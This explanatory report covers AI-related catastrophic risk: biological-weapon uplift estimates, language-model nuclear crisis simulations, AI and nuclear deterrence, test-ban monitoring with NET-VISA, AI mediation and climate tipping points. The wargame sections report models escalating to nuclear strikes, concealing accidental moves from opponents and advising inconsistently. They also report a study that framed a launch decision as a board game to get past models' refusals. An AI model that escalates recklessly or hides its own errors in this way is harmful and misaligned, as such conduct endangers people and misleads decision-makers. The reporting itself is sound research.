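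He then changes the values to represent AI that passes two tests. A randomized trial must show that it enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus of moderate complexity, and a panel of experts must judge its attack plans satisfactory. The ranges in brackets are his 90% intervals.

| Righetti's estimate | Without such AI | With such AI and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
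| People able to carry out the technical work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

In Righetti's forecast, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because he thinks the newly capable are much less likely than laboratory biologists to attempt an attack. The median forecasts of six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work were somewhat lower, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. An abstract on the website of GovAI, the research organization that published the report, gives those lower figures as Righetti's own.

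The trial by Hong and colleagues indicates that mid-2025 models had probably not passed the first test on this scale. Even at the top of the confidence interval, language models would have added between 10 and 11 percentage points to beginners' success rate, about as much as the test requires, and the tasks were simplified. Nobody has comparable data for the models of 2026.

The least certain input is probably the number of people who would try. Righetti estimates it at well under one in a million a year, and there have been too few biological attacks to check a figure that small. If it were ten times too high or too low, the final risk estimate would be too.

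### Developers' own assessments

AI companies publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. Each company chooses the tests and decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic calls help with known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and help with novel ones CB-2. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion in June about the more powerful Mythos 5, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It wrote that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The technology site Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI rated the biological and chemical risk from GPT-6 Astra as High, one level below Critical.

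*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a more open-ended test that OpenAI ran on Astra's successor. Two leading pandemic scientists from outside the company used a version without safeguards to try to draw out ideas for new biological threats, and found that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel. Using outside experts makes the finding more credible, but there were only two, and their full report is secret because publishing it could be dangerous.

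These assessments cover the danger from trained biologists, which the trial with beginners doesn't. Trained biologists need less help and are better able to spot a model's mistakes. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Righetti wants trials with expert teams to begin soon, but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

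### AI in biological defence

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) tested this software on tens of thousands of AI-designed variants of 72 harmful proteins. The software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to remain harmful. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the missed variants would have worked.

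Screening orders for synthetic DNA protects people only if suppliers do it. The United States introduced new rules on these orders in late 2026, and biosecurity experts gave them qualified praise, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

Evidence on treatments is more preliminary. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents* (Swanson et al., 2025), a team of AI agents designed 92 small antibody-like proteins against the virus that causes Covid-19, two of which bound better to recent variants in laboratory tests. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients who had a chronic lung disease, a drug that Insilico Medicine had developed with AI appeared to improve lung function. Neither result shows that AI can deliver a vaccine or drug to billions of people within months, since clinical trials and manufacturing remain slow.

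Some research could be used both to treat disease and to cause it. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design the complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the research organization RAND, the presenter called the experiment a warning sign.

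### From an epidemic to extinction

An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill about one in 80,000 people worldwide. Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths is about 0.03% of the world's population. The top of his range, 10 million, is below the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million deaths from Covid-19 and its effects in 2020 and 2021. Pandemics of that size are global tragedies, but humanity has recovered from much worse.

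Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics per century is equivalent to about 0.034% a year. If human-caused epidemics with over 100,000 deaths have a yearly probability of 0.3%, about one in nine would have to become an existential catastrophe for his estimate to be right. At 1.5%, it would be about one in 44. Both shares look high, since several natural pandemics have killed more than 100,000 people in the past century and none came close to ending civilization. Ord could reply that natural pandemics are a poor guide to engineered ones, and that the yearly risk will rise as biotechnology improves.

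To cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach almost everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill nearly all of them despite differences in immunity and efforts to isolate. No known virus has done anything like this, so teaching beginners to make known viruses mainly raises the risk of smaller disasters. The existential danger depends much more on whether AI helps skilled people create something new. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 14,000 to 50,000 a year if AI also helps to discover dangerous viruses. Both figures are averages over attacks by individuals and tiny groups, and they leave out state weapons programmes, which have far more money and expertise.

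## Simulated crises and the effect of AI on nuclear deterrence

AI bears mainly on one of the two guesses behind Ord's estimate for nuclear war, the chance that a full-scale war happens. It could change the advice leaders get in a crisis, the warnings they see, and their confidence that their own weapons would survive an attack. Researchers have studied the advice by having language models play out simulated crises. They rely on technical and strategic argument to judge whether weapons would survive an attack, because nobody can test a nuclear first strike.

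### Second-strike capability

A state has a second-strike capability if it could suffer a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two rivals both have it, attacking first is suicidal. The number of weapons that would survive a first strike matters more than the number a state owns, so the United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China keep some missiles on trucks that move between hiding places.

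Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained the theory of nuclear deterrence in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Nuclear weapons limit what a stronger state can demand. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give way on matters Russia considers vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. The outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers therefore depends less on strength than on which side is willing to take the greater risk.

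An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear forces at once. If the rival had 100 launchers and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them would be only 37%. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

### Payne's tournament

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

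The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, running from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw descriptions of the actions but not the values Payne gave them for scoring. Concessions had negative values, all-out conventional war was 100, a first tactical nuclear strike (against military targets in the disputed area) was 450 and full strategic war was 1,000. To represent accidents, Payne gave any action at the nuclear levels a 5–15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the model had chosen.

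| Highest level reached | Share of all games in which either side reached it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or above) | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | Three instances | 0% | 7% | 14% |

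Accounts of the study apply the 95% figure to different results. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to signalling in the headline but quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use. Both figures appear in his paper. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached 450 or above in 20 of the 21.

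The second figure may slightly overstate actual use. The ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities, at 850, above a tactical strike, so a side that made the threat without firing anything counts toward the figure. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Between 17 and 20 games therefore included a nuclear strike, which is still at least 80%.

Gemini deliberately chose strategic war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side heard that the other was about to attack and that the first to strike would probably survive. In the other two instances, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule raised it to 1,000.

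No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Payne counted 268 nuclear moves that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them. Accidents happened in 18 games, and no model told its opponent that one of its moves had been unintended.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, its median highest level was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it reached the tactical threshold in 17% of games. With a deadline, the median was 900 and it reached the threshold in every game. In one game, whichever side held more territory on turn 15 would win a whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and won after ordering a tactical strike, reasoning that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

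Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios. Both scenarios in which a side's survival was at stake had deadlines. GPT-5.2 also played only six sides without a deadline and eight with one.

### Earlier games and human players

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already found that language models tended to escalate when they ran invented countries. All five models tested had positive average escalation scores from the first turn. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26 over 14 turns, while GPT-4's rose from 5 to 11 and then fell back to 6. In rare cases the games ended in nuclear use.

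Neither study included human players. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found considerable agreement overall, but significant differences in individual actions and strategy. Payne says this result shows that models were significantly more aggressive than people, which is a stronger claim than the paper's own summary makes. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't be used to determine whether experts would have used nuclear weapons less often than Payne's models did.

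A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found lower rates. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, with real countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

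Part of the gap arises because a whole game includes many decisions, any of which could cross a threshold. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in the models, the scenarios and the rules.

### Rules, instructions and missing stakes

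Payne's rules favoured escalation. Territory shifted towards the side that took the more forceful action, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats against cities gained much less territory until one side had used a tactical weapon. Both sides lost some of their forces in nuclear strikes, but civilian deaths didn't count towards victory or defeat. A player trying to win under these rules has good reason to use nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence about what the same models would advise in a real crisis.

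The models' answers also depend heavily on instructions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy an opponent unable to retaliate. In a version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

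Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Models can give different answers even to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts.

A model also faces no danger in a simulated crisis. Payne suggests that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may depend partly on fear, which weighed heavily on Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Experts in a wargame aren't in danger either, so comparing models with them doesn't show how fear affects the decision to use nuclear weapons. Payne also raises the possibility that the taboo is weaker than it looks and has held only because no leader has yet faced enough pressure to break it.

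Nobody can turn these results into a probability of nuclear war, because no state is known to have put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons, and Payne says nobody proposes to. The more realistic danger is that staff use models to summarize intelligence or draft options for leaders. A model whose recommendation changes with the deadline, the language or a repeat of the same question would be unreliable in that role, even if a person makes the final decision.

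### Three ways to defeat a second strike

AI could also undermine deterrence by helping one state disarm another. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways it could help: destroying all the rival's weapons in a first strike, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, and shooting down whatever the rival fires in return.

To destroy all the weapons, an attacker would have to find the submarines and mobile launchers. AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, underwater drones and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up a moving submarine's wake. It could also search satellite images for launchers far faster than human analysts can, which would reduce the area an attacker would need to bomb.

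Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Seawater blocks most radar signals, the oceans are getting noisier and submarines quieter, and drones have limited range. Defenders can use simple countermeasures, such as playing recordings of a submarine underwater, covering roads with netting or building dummy launchers. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy often tracked Soviet submarines well, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

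Disabling the command network looks harder in some respects and more uncertain in others. The American network has more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy. Winter-Levy thinks AI-assisted hacking is the most plausible threat and the hardest to assess. It might at least delay retaliation while other attacks proceeded. But an attacker can't test malware on the real network without risking discovery, and discovery could start a war. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered retaliation if the country has been destroyed.

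Missile defence has to track objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour. AI could help tell real warheads from decoys, but rivals can hide or falsify the test data it would learn from. Decoys are also much cheaper than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, American officials are discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

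### Pimpale's argument from cost

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that these obstacles are mostly financial and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, reducing the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to consider one.

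He measures the change with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so one side can always add missiles for less than the other spends to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defence would have the advantage.

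That example depends on the cost falling a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only make the two prices equal, although a much richer state might then be able to outspend its rival.

Pimpale's evidence also leaves part of the tenfold fall unexplained. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development takes 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales take another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from production. Pimpale gives some reason to expect savings there but doesn't show that they would be large enough. He points out that much of production is also engineering and paperwork, and that a device that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

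The two sides disagree most about whether defenders will have time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect each improvement in detection to meet a countermeasure, as happened throughout the Cold War. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a state could be ready for a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead, and expects that state to improve its methods faster than the defender can respond. Lalwani agrees that a very fast AI takeoff could change her conclusion.

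Cheap countermeasures weaken Pimpale's argument, because a country doesn't need advanced AI to put nets over its roads. A president would also have to trust the system completely before ordering an attack that nobody could rehearse, because a single submarine the AI had missed could destroy dozens of cities.

### Why the belief alone could cause a war

Merely fearing the loss of its second-strike capability can lead a government to act dangerously. Pimpale expects such a government to build more weapons, prepare to attack its rival's satellites and keep its forces ready to launch on warning, which means firing before any enemy warhead has landed. It might also sabotage the rival's AI projects or bomb its data centres. These attacks would work only before the rival's lead became too large, so the government would have a reason to hurry.

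Some of these reactions are safer than others. Extra submarines or better-hidden launchers make a second strike more secure, which reduces the pressure to fire first. Launching on warning increases that pressure. It protects missiles that might not survive an attack, but leaves only minutes to discover that a warning is false, as the warnings of 1979 and 1980 were.

The leading state can make the problem worse without intending to attack. For defence, it may want satellites that track launchers, or interceptors to stop a small North Korean strike, but Russia or China would see either as preparation for a disarming strike. Pimpale thinks a treaty could limit such systems, but sees little reason for the leading state to sign one, since it would benefit only the state that is behind. This route to war is more plausible than a successful disarming strike, because it requires only that governments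 fear such a strike.

### AI in warning and command systems

Nuclear forces could use AI to make fewer mistakes. Jack Shanahan, a US Air Force lieutenant general, lists better early warning, more consistent tracking of other countries' forces and safer warheads among the possible benefits. An AI system doesn't get tired, and if it analysed sensor data faster, leaders would have more time to think. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) concludes that the risks of making decisions much faster, or with less human involvement, probably outweigh the benefits. Commanders could use the extra time to respond sooner.

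He also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, especially under pressure. An invented example shows how this could outweigh the gain from fewer errors. Suppose a warning system gives two false alarms a year and officers believe one in a thousand of them, an average of 0.002 mistaken beliefs a year. If AI cut false alarms to one every five years, but officers trusted the system so much that they believed one in 50, the average would double to 0.004.

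In 1979 and 1980, officers recognized the false warnings by checking other sensors. That safeguard would be weaker if one AI system combined all the sensor data into a single assessment, because an error in the system could affect everything the officers saw. AI could also strengthen the safeguard if each sensor had its own independently built AI system.

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. He considered indirect use almost certain, because armed forces were already adopting AI for intelligence, surveillance and planning. Leaders might then base a nuclear decision on an AI system's output without knowing it. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options.

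### The US–China statement on human control

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't binding, and Shanahan wrote ten months later that it remained to be seen whether later American administrations would follow through on it. As of August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven nuclear-armed states that had said in some form that people would keep this control: the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Their count doesn't include the other two, Israel and North Korea.

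The statement is easy to keep to because it rules out something that no government is known to want. It covers the decision to launch, but not the use of AI to identify an incoming attack, track a rival's submarines or draft the options a president sees. Governments have been reluctant to promise more. Shanahan notes that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI called for human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but that the final version didn't mention nuclear weapons.

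## AI tools for arms control verification, test-ban monitoring and crisis diplomacy

Governments are more willing to limit their weapons if they can check that their rivals are doing the same. AI could make such checks more reliable and might help rivals in a crisis find terms they can both accept. The best evidence comes from nuclear test monitoring, where analysts have used a machine learning system since 2018.

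### How the test-ban network detects an event

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, but the treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. In February 2026, the organization reported that 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified and operating (CTBTO, 2026). Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations pick up very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

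An underground test may leak no detectable gas, so the seismic signal is often the main evidence. Monitoring stations send their recordings to a data centre in Vienna, where software compares each station's average signal strength over a few moments with its average over a longer period. If the ratio passes a threshold, the software records an arrival and its time, strength and direction. A second program groups arrivals from different stations that could have come from the same event, and analysts correct the resulting list of events.

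Grouping arrivals into events is difficult because up to 90% of the arrivals are noise. In one week of March 2009, the network recorded about 120,000 arrivals, but analysts confirmed only 832 events. Machine learning can help pick out real signals, link them to events and tell explosions from earthquakes.

### NET-VISA

The system that analysts use for linking signals comes from Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013), in *NET-VISA*. It searches for the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded. If *X* is a possible set of events and *y* is the recorded data, Bayes' rule gives

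*P*(*X* | *y*) ∝ *P*(*X*) × *P*(*y* | *X*)

*P*(*X*) is the probability of those events before anyone looks at the data, based on where and how often earthquakes happen. *P*(*y* | *X*) is the probability that the stations would record this data if the events had happened. NET-VISA learns both from past bulletins. Unlike the older system, it also treats an event as less likely if a nearby station should have recorded it but didn't.

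Arora and colleagues compared both systems with the analysts' list for that week in 2009.

| Magnitude of event | Number of events | Found by the older system | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 36 | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| 3–4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| Above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Unknown | 74 | 64.9% | 83.8% |
| All | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |

NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the older system, and it improved most on the small ones, which matter most for catching a state that hides its tests. The data centre in Vienna then ran its own three-month trial in 2012, in which NET-VISA matched 6,814 of 7,898 reviewed events (86%) and the older system matched 5,921 (75%). About half of the events each system reported did not match any in the reviewed bulletin.

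Some of those apparent errors were probably real events that the analysts had missed. Arora and colleagues checked this against a bulletin for the continental United States that draws on many more stations. Of the 132 events it listed, NET-VISA had found 19 and the analysts four. *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association* confirms that NET-VISA generally outperforms the older system but finds that it misses some events the older one detects.

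NET-VISA learns from past earthquakes, so it might overlook an explosion in a place that never has earthquakes. Its designers therefore give every point on Earth a small chance of an event. When the data centre reprocessed the records from 2013, the unusual location of that year's North Korean test barely affected its score, because so many stations had recorded it. There would be less evidence for a much smaller test, so its location would affect its score more.

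By September 2025 the organization was adding NET-VISA's events to its standard lists, as Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) report in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*. Other tools are still at the research stage. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) describes a successor to NET-VISA that works directly from the raw recordings. This could help with repeated tests at one site, since five events at North Korea's test site produced very similar traces. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Heck, Garcia and Tibi trained a deep learning model to pick signals out of the network's own data. It found about as many real signals as models trained on other data and produced a tenth as many false ones.

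### Why an accurate classifier still raises false alarms

The data centre's trial implies about 32,000 reviewed events a year, nearly all of them natural. A classifier that mistook 0.1% of 30,000 natural events for nuclear tests would raise 30 false alarms a year. If a state carried out one test a year and the classifier always recognized it, only one alarm in 31 would be real. In most recent years there has been no confirmed test, so every alarm would have been false.

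The same problem affects published accuracy figures. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) tested several models on earthquakes, explosions and surface events such as landslides in the Pacific Northwest. One of the best models recognized 93% of the explosions, and 98% of the events it labelled as explosions were explosions. The 98% figure depends on explosions being common in the test data, and it would be far lower for nuclear tests in a worldwide list of events. The models' confidence also fell sharply for weak signals and for stations more than 60 km away, and the test-ban network often has to rely on stations much further away.

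Independent evidence can make the false alarms manageable. If a second check wrongly supported only 1% of the 30 false alarms a year, about one would remain every three years. Analysts provide one such check. In *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026) found that experts had rejected more than 58% of the automatically detected events in their data. The paper's method scores how well each event fits the physics, including which stations should have detected it, and could remove many false events before an analyst sees them.

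### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

A dispute in 2026 showed how little software can do with a very weak signal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that in February the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, with a magnitude of about 2.75. China denied it. The test-ban organization first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test that day. Eleven days later it added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports both statements.

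They are compatible, because the network can identify possible nuclear explosions only if they are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The organization said the 2020 events were far below that level and that it couldn't determine their cause from this data alone. An outside expert told NPR the same (Connecticut Public, 2026). A better algorithm might find more events of this size, but the recordings may not contain enough information to show what caused them.

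The treaty provides other ways to settle such a dispute, including on-site inspections, but only once it is in force. Until then, unresolved suspicions can still affect policy. In October 2025, President Trump told his administration to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026) think he was probably referring to alleged small tests by Russia and China. In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, they propose a way for inspectors to check such allegations.

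Nuclear states may legally explode small amounts of plutonium inside steel vessels as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs. The debris gives off gamma rays whose energies depend on the experiment's yield (the nuclear energy it released) and on things inspectors may not know, such as how much plutonium the vessel held and what shielded it. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues simulated 66 million combinations of these conditions and trained a model to estimate the yield. From gamma-ray measurements taken a month to a year after a test, the model could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether the yield had exceeded 1 kg of TNT, even when it was within 100 g of that limit.

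Nobody has yet tried the method on a real test. It measures yield, but the current rule concerns the chain reaction, which leaves no direct trace in the gamma rays. States would have to let inspectors place a detector beside the vessel, and would probably have to agree on a yield limit too. The paper suggests such a limit might be easier to verify than the current rule.

### Inspecting arsenals

Satellites, surveillance cameras and public records are already routine tools for checking nuclear activities. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN at CTBTO Science and Technology Conference 2025* describes a non-governmental group's work on detecting nuclear tests with satellite images. Image-recognition software could compare pictures of a site and mark new tunnels or unusual traffic. Language models could search company filings, shipping records and local news in many languages. The International Atomic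 Energy Agency uses cameras in civilian nuclear plants to help check that nobody diverts material to weapons, and software could pick out the few frames in which a container moves. Nearly all this material shows lawful activity, so false alarms would again be a problem.

Checking a warhead is harder, because its owner won't let a foreign inspector see the design. One proposal is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the object and shows only a green or a red light. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) uses probability models to study how much confidence such an inspection could justify, and notes that there is very little past data to build them from. Adding AI to the device could make it harder to trust, because the inspector would worry that the owner had trained it to show green for a fake, and the owner that it had stored details of the warhead.

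The United States and Russia now have no treaty under which they could use such tools to verify limits on their strategic forces. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States did not respond to a Russian offer to keep to the central limits informally. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that Russia proposed to observe the limits without verification, and that American funding cuts have reduced the capacity to carry out any later agreement.

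Inspections had stopped long before New START expired. According to NTI, an American non-profit, both sides suspended them during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia stopped carrying out its verification duties in February 2023. The treaty's ban on interfering with the satellites and other equipment that each side used to monitor the other has now lapsed too. AI can help analysts count silos and submarines in satellite images, but no image shows how many warheads are inside a closed missile, which inspectors could check at a base under New START.

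### AI mediators and crisis diplomacy

The largest experiments on AI mediation involved ordinary citizens. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model called the Habermas Machine to write statements that groups would rate highly. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a topic such as Brexit, immigration or the minimum wage. The model drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse, then revised it after the members criticized it.

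The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views also often converged. This is good evidence that a language model can summarize a disagreement in words that both sides accept, at least when they are talking in good faith.

A nuclear crisis differs in ways that affect this skill. The British participants had no reason to hide their opinions and lost nothing if the discussion failed, whereas leaders in a crisis bluff about what they would accept, and a mistake could kill millions. Leaders may also need terms they can't announce. In 1962 President Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession he didn't want to defend in public. A system that looks for the statement with the widest approval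 would not naturally suggest such a deal.

Leaders would also need to trust an AI mediator. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and Chinese or Russian officials would have good reason not to type their real negotiating position into an American company's model. Each side could use its own model in private to draft proposals or predict objections, but language models have tended to escalate when playing leaders in simulated crises. A useful next test would be to give experienced diplomats conflicting secret instructions and a deadline, then compare the agreements they reach with and without AI.

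### Evidence that a rival will accept

Machine learning works best with many examples, but there are very few examples of cheating on nuclear treaties. Since the test ban opened for signature in 1996, the only confirmed nuclear tests have been those by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017. Researchers therefore train their systems on earthquakes, mining blasts and simulations. A model that does well on these may fail on a real violation, particularly if the violator has planned how to evade detection.

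A state could hide a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the signal, or by timing it to coincide with a mine blast or the aftershocks of an earthquake. Better software can make some of these tricks harder. In the 27 hours after Japan's great earthquake of March 2011, NET-VISA, a newer detection program, matched 862 of the 1,078 reviewed events, compared with 747 for the older system. But a state that knew how a detector worked could test methods against it until one escaped detection.

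AI also makes it easier to fake evidence. A government could publish a fake satellite image of a rival's missile site, or dismiss a genuine one as fake. Images from several independent satellites are harder to fake or deny, as are seismic records from stations in many countries. Members of the test-ban organization receive the same data and can analyse it themselves, so none has to rely on a rival's account of what the stations recorded.

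An accused government can also dispute the analysis, and it can easily reject a classifier that gives only a probability. Cohen and colleagues designed their method so that an analyst can explain each decision in physical terms, for example by pointing to a nearby station that should have recorded the event but didn't. Such explanations may matter more than a small gain in accuracy for persuading a sceptical state.

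Even convincing evidence has limited political effect. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999 partly because senators doubted that anyone could detect violations. Arora and colleagues hoped that better monitoring would improve the treaty's chances of ratification. Monitoring has since improved, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

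## Machine learning for climate tipping points, and AI's own emissions

Governments could prepare for an abrupt change in the climate if they knew it was coming. Machine learning might help predict it, but there are few past cases to learn from, as is also true of cheating on nuclear treaties. AI also affects the climate directly, through the electricity its computers use and the energy it might save elsewhere.

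### Why systems slow down before they tip

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change in conditions abruptly moves a system into a very different state, from which it is hard to return. *Early warnings for multi-stage transitions in dynamics on networks* gives the example of a lake that switches from clear to turbid water. Rising carbon dioxide could also cause rapid changes in low cloud cover, and according to *Tipping point forecasting in nonstationary dynamics on function spaces*, lowering carbon dioxide might not readily undo them.

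Most warning methods look for critical slowing down, which means that a system near a threshold takes longer to recover from small disturbances. A model with one variable, *x*, shows why:

d*x*/d*t* = *μ* − *x*²

Here *μ* stands for outside conditions. While *μ* is positive, the system settles at *x* = √*μ*. After a small push, the disturbance shrinks as *e*^(−*λt*), where *λ* = 2√*μ* is the recovery rate. As *μ* falls towards zero, so does the recovery rate. When *μ* is negative, the system has no resting state and *x* diverges.

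Real systems constantly receive small random pushes, for instance from the weather. When these pushes take longer to fade, they accumulate and the system wanders further from its resting state. Its variance is *σ*²/(2*λ*), where *σ* is the strength of the pushes. Successive readings also become more alike, and the correlation between readings one time unit apart (the autocorrelation) is *e*^(−*λ*).

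| Conditions, *μ* | Recovery rate, *λ* | Variance compared with the first row | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 times | 0.37 |
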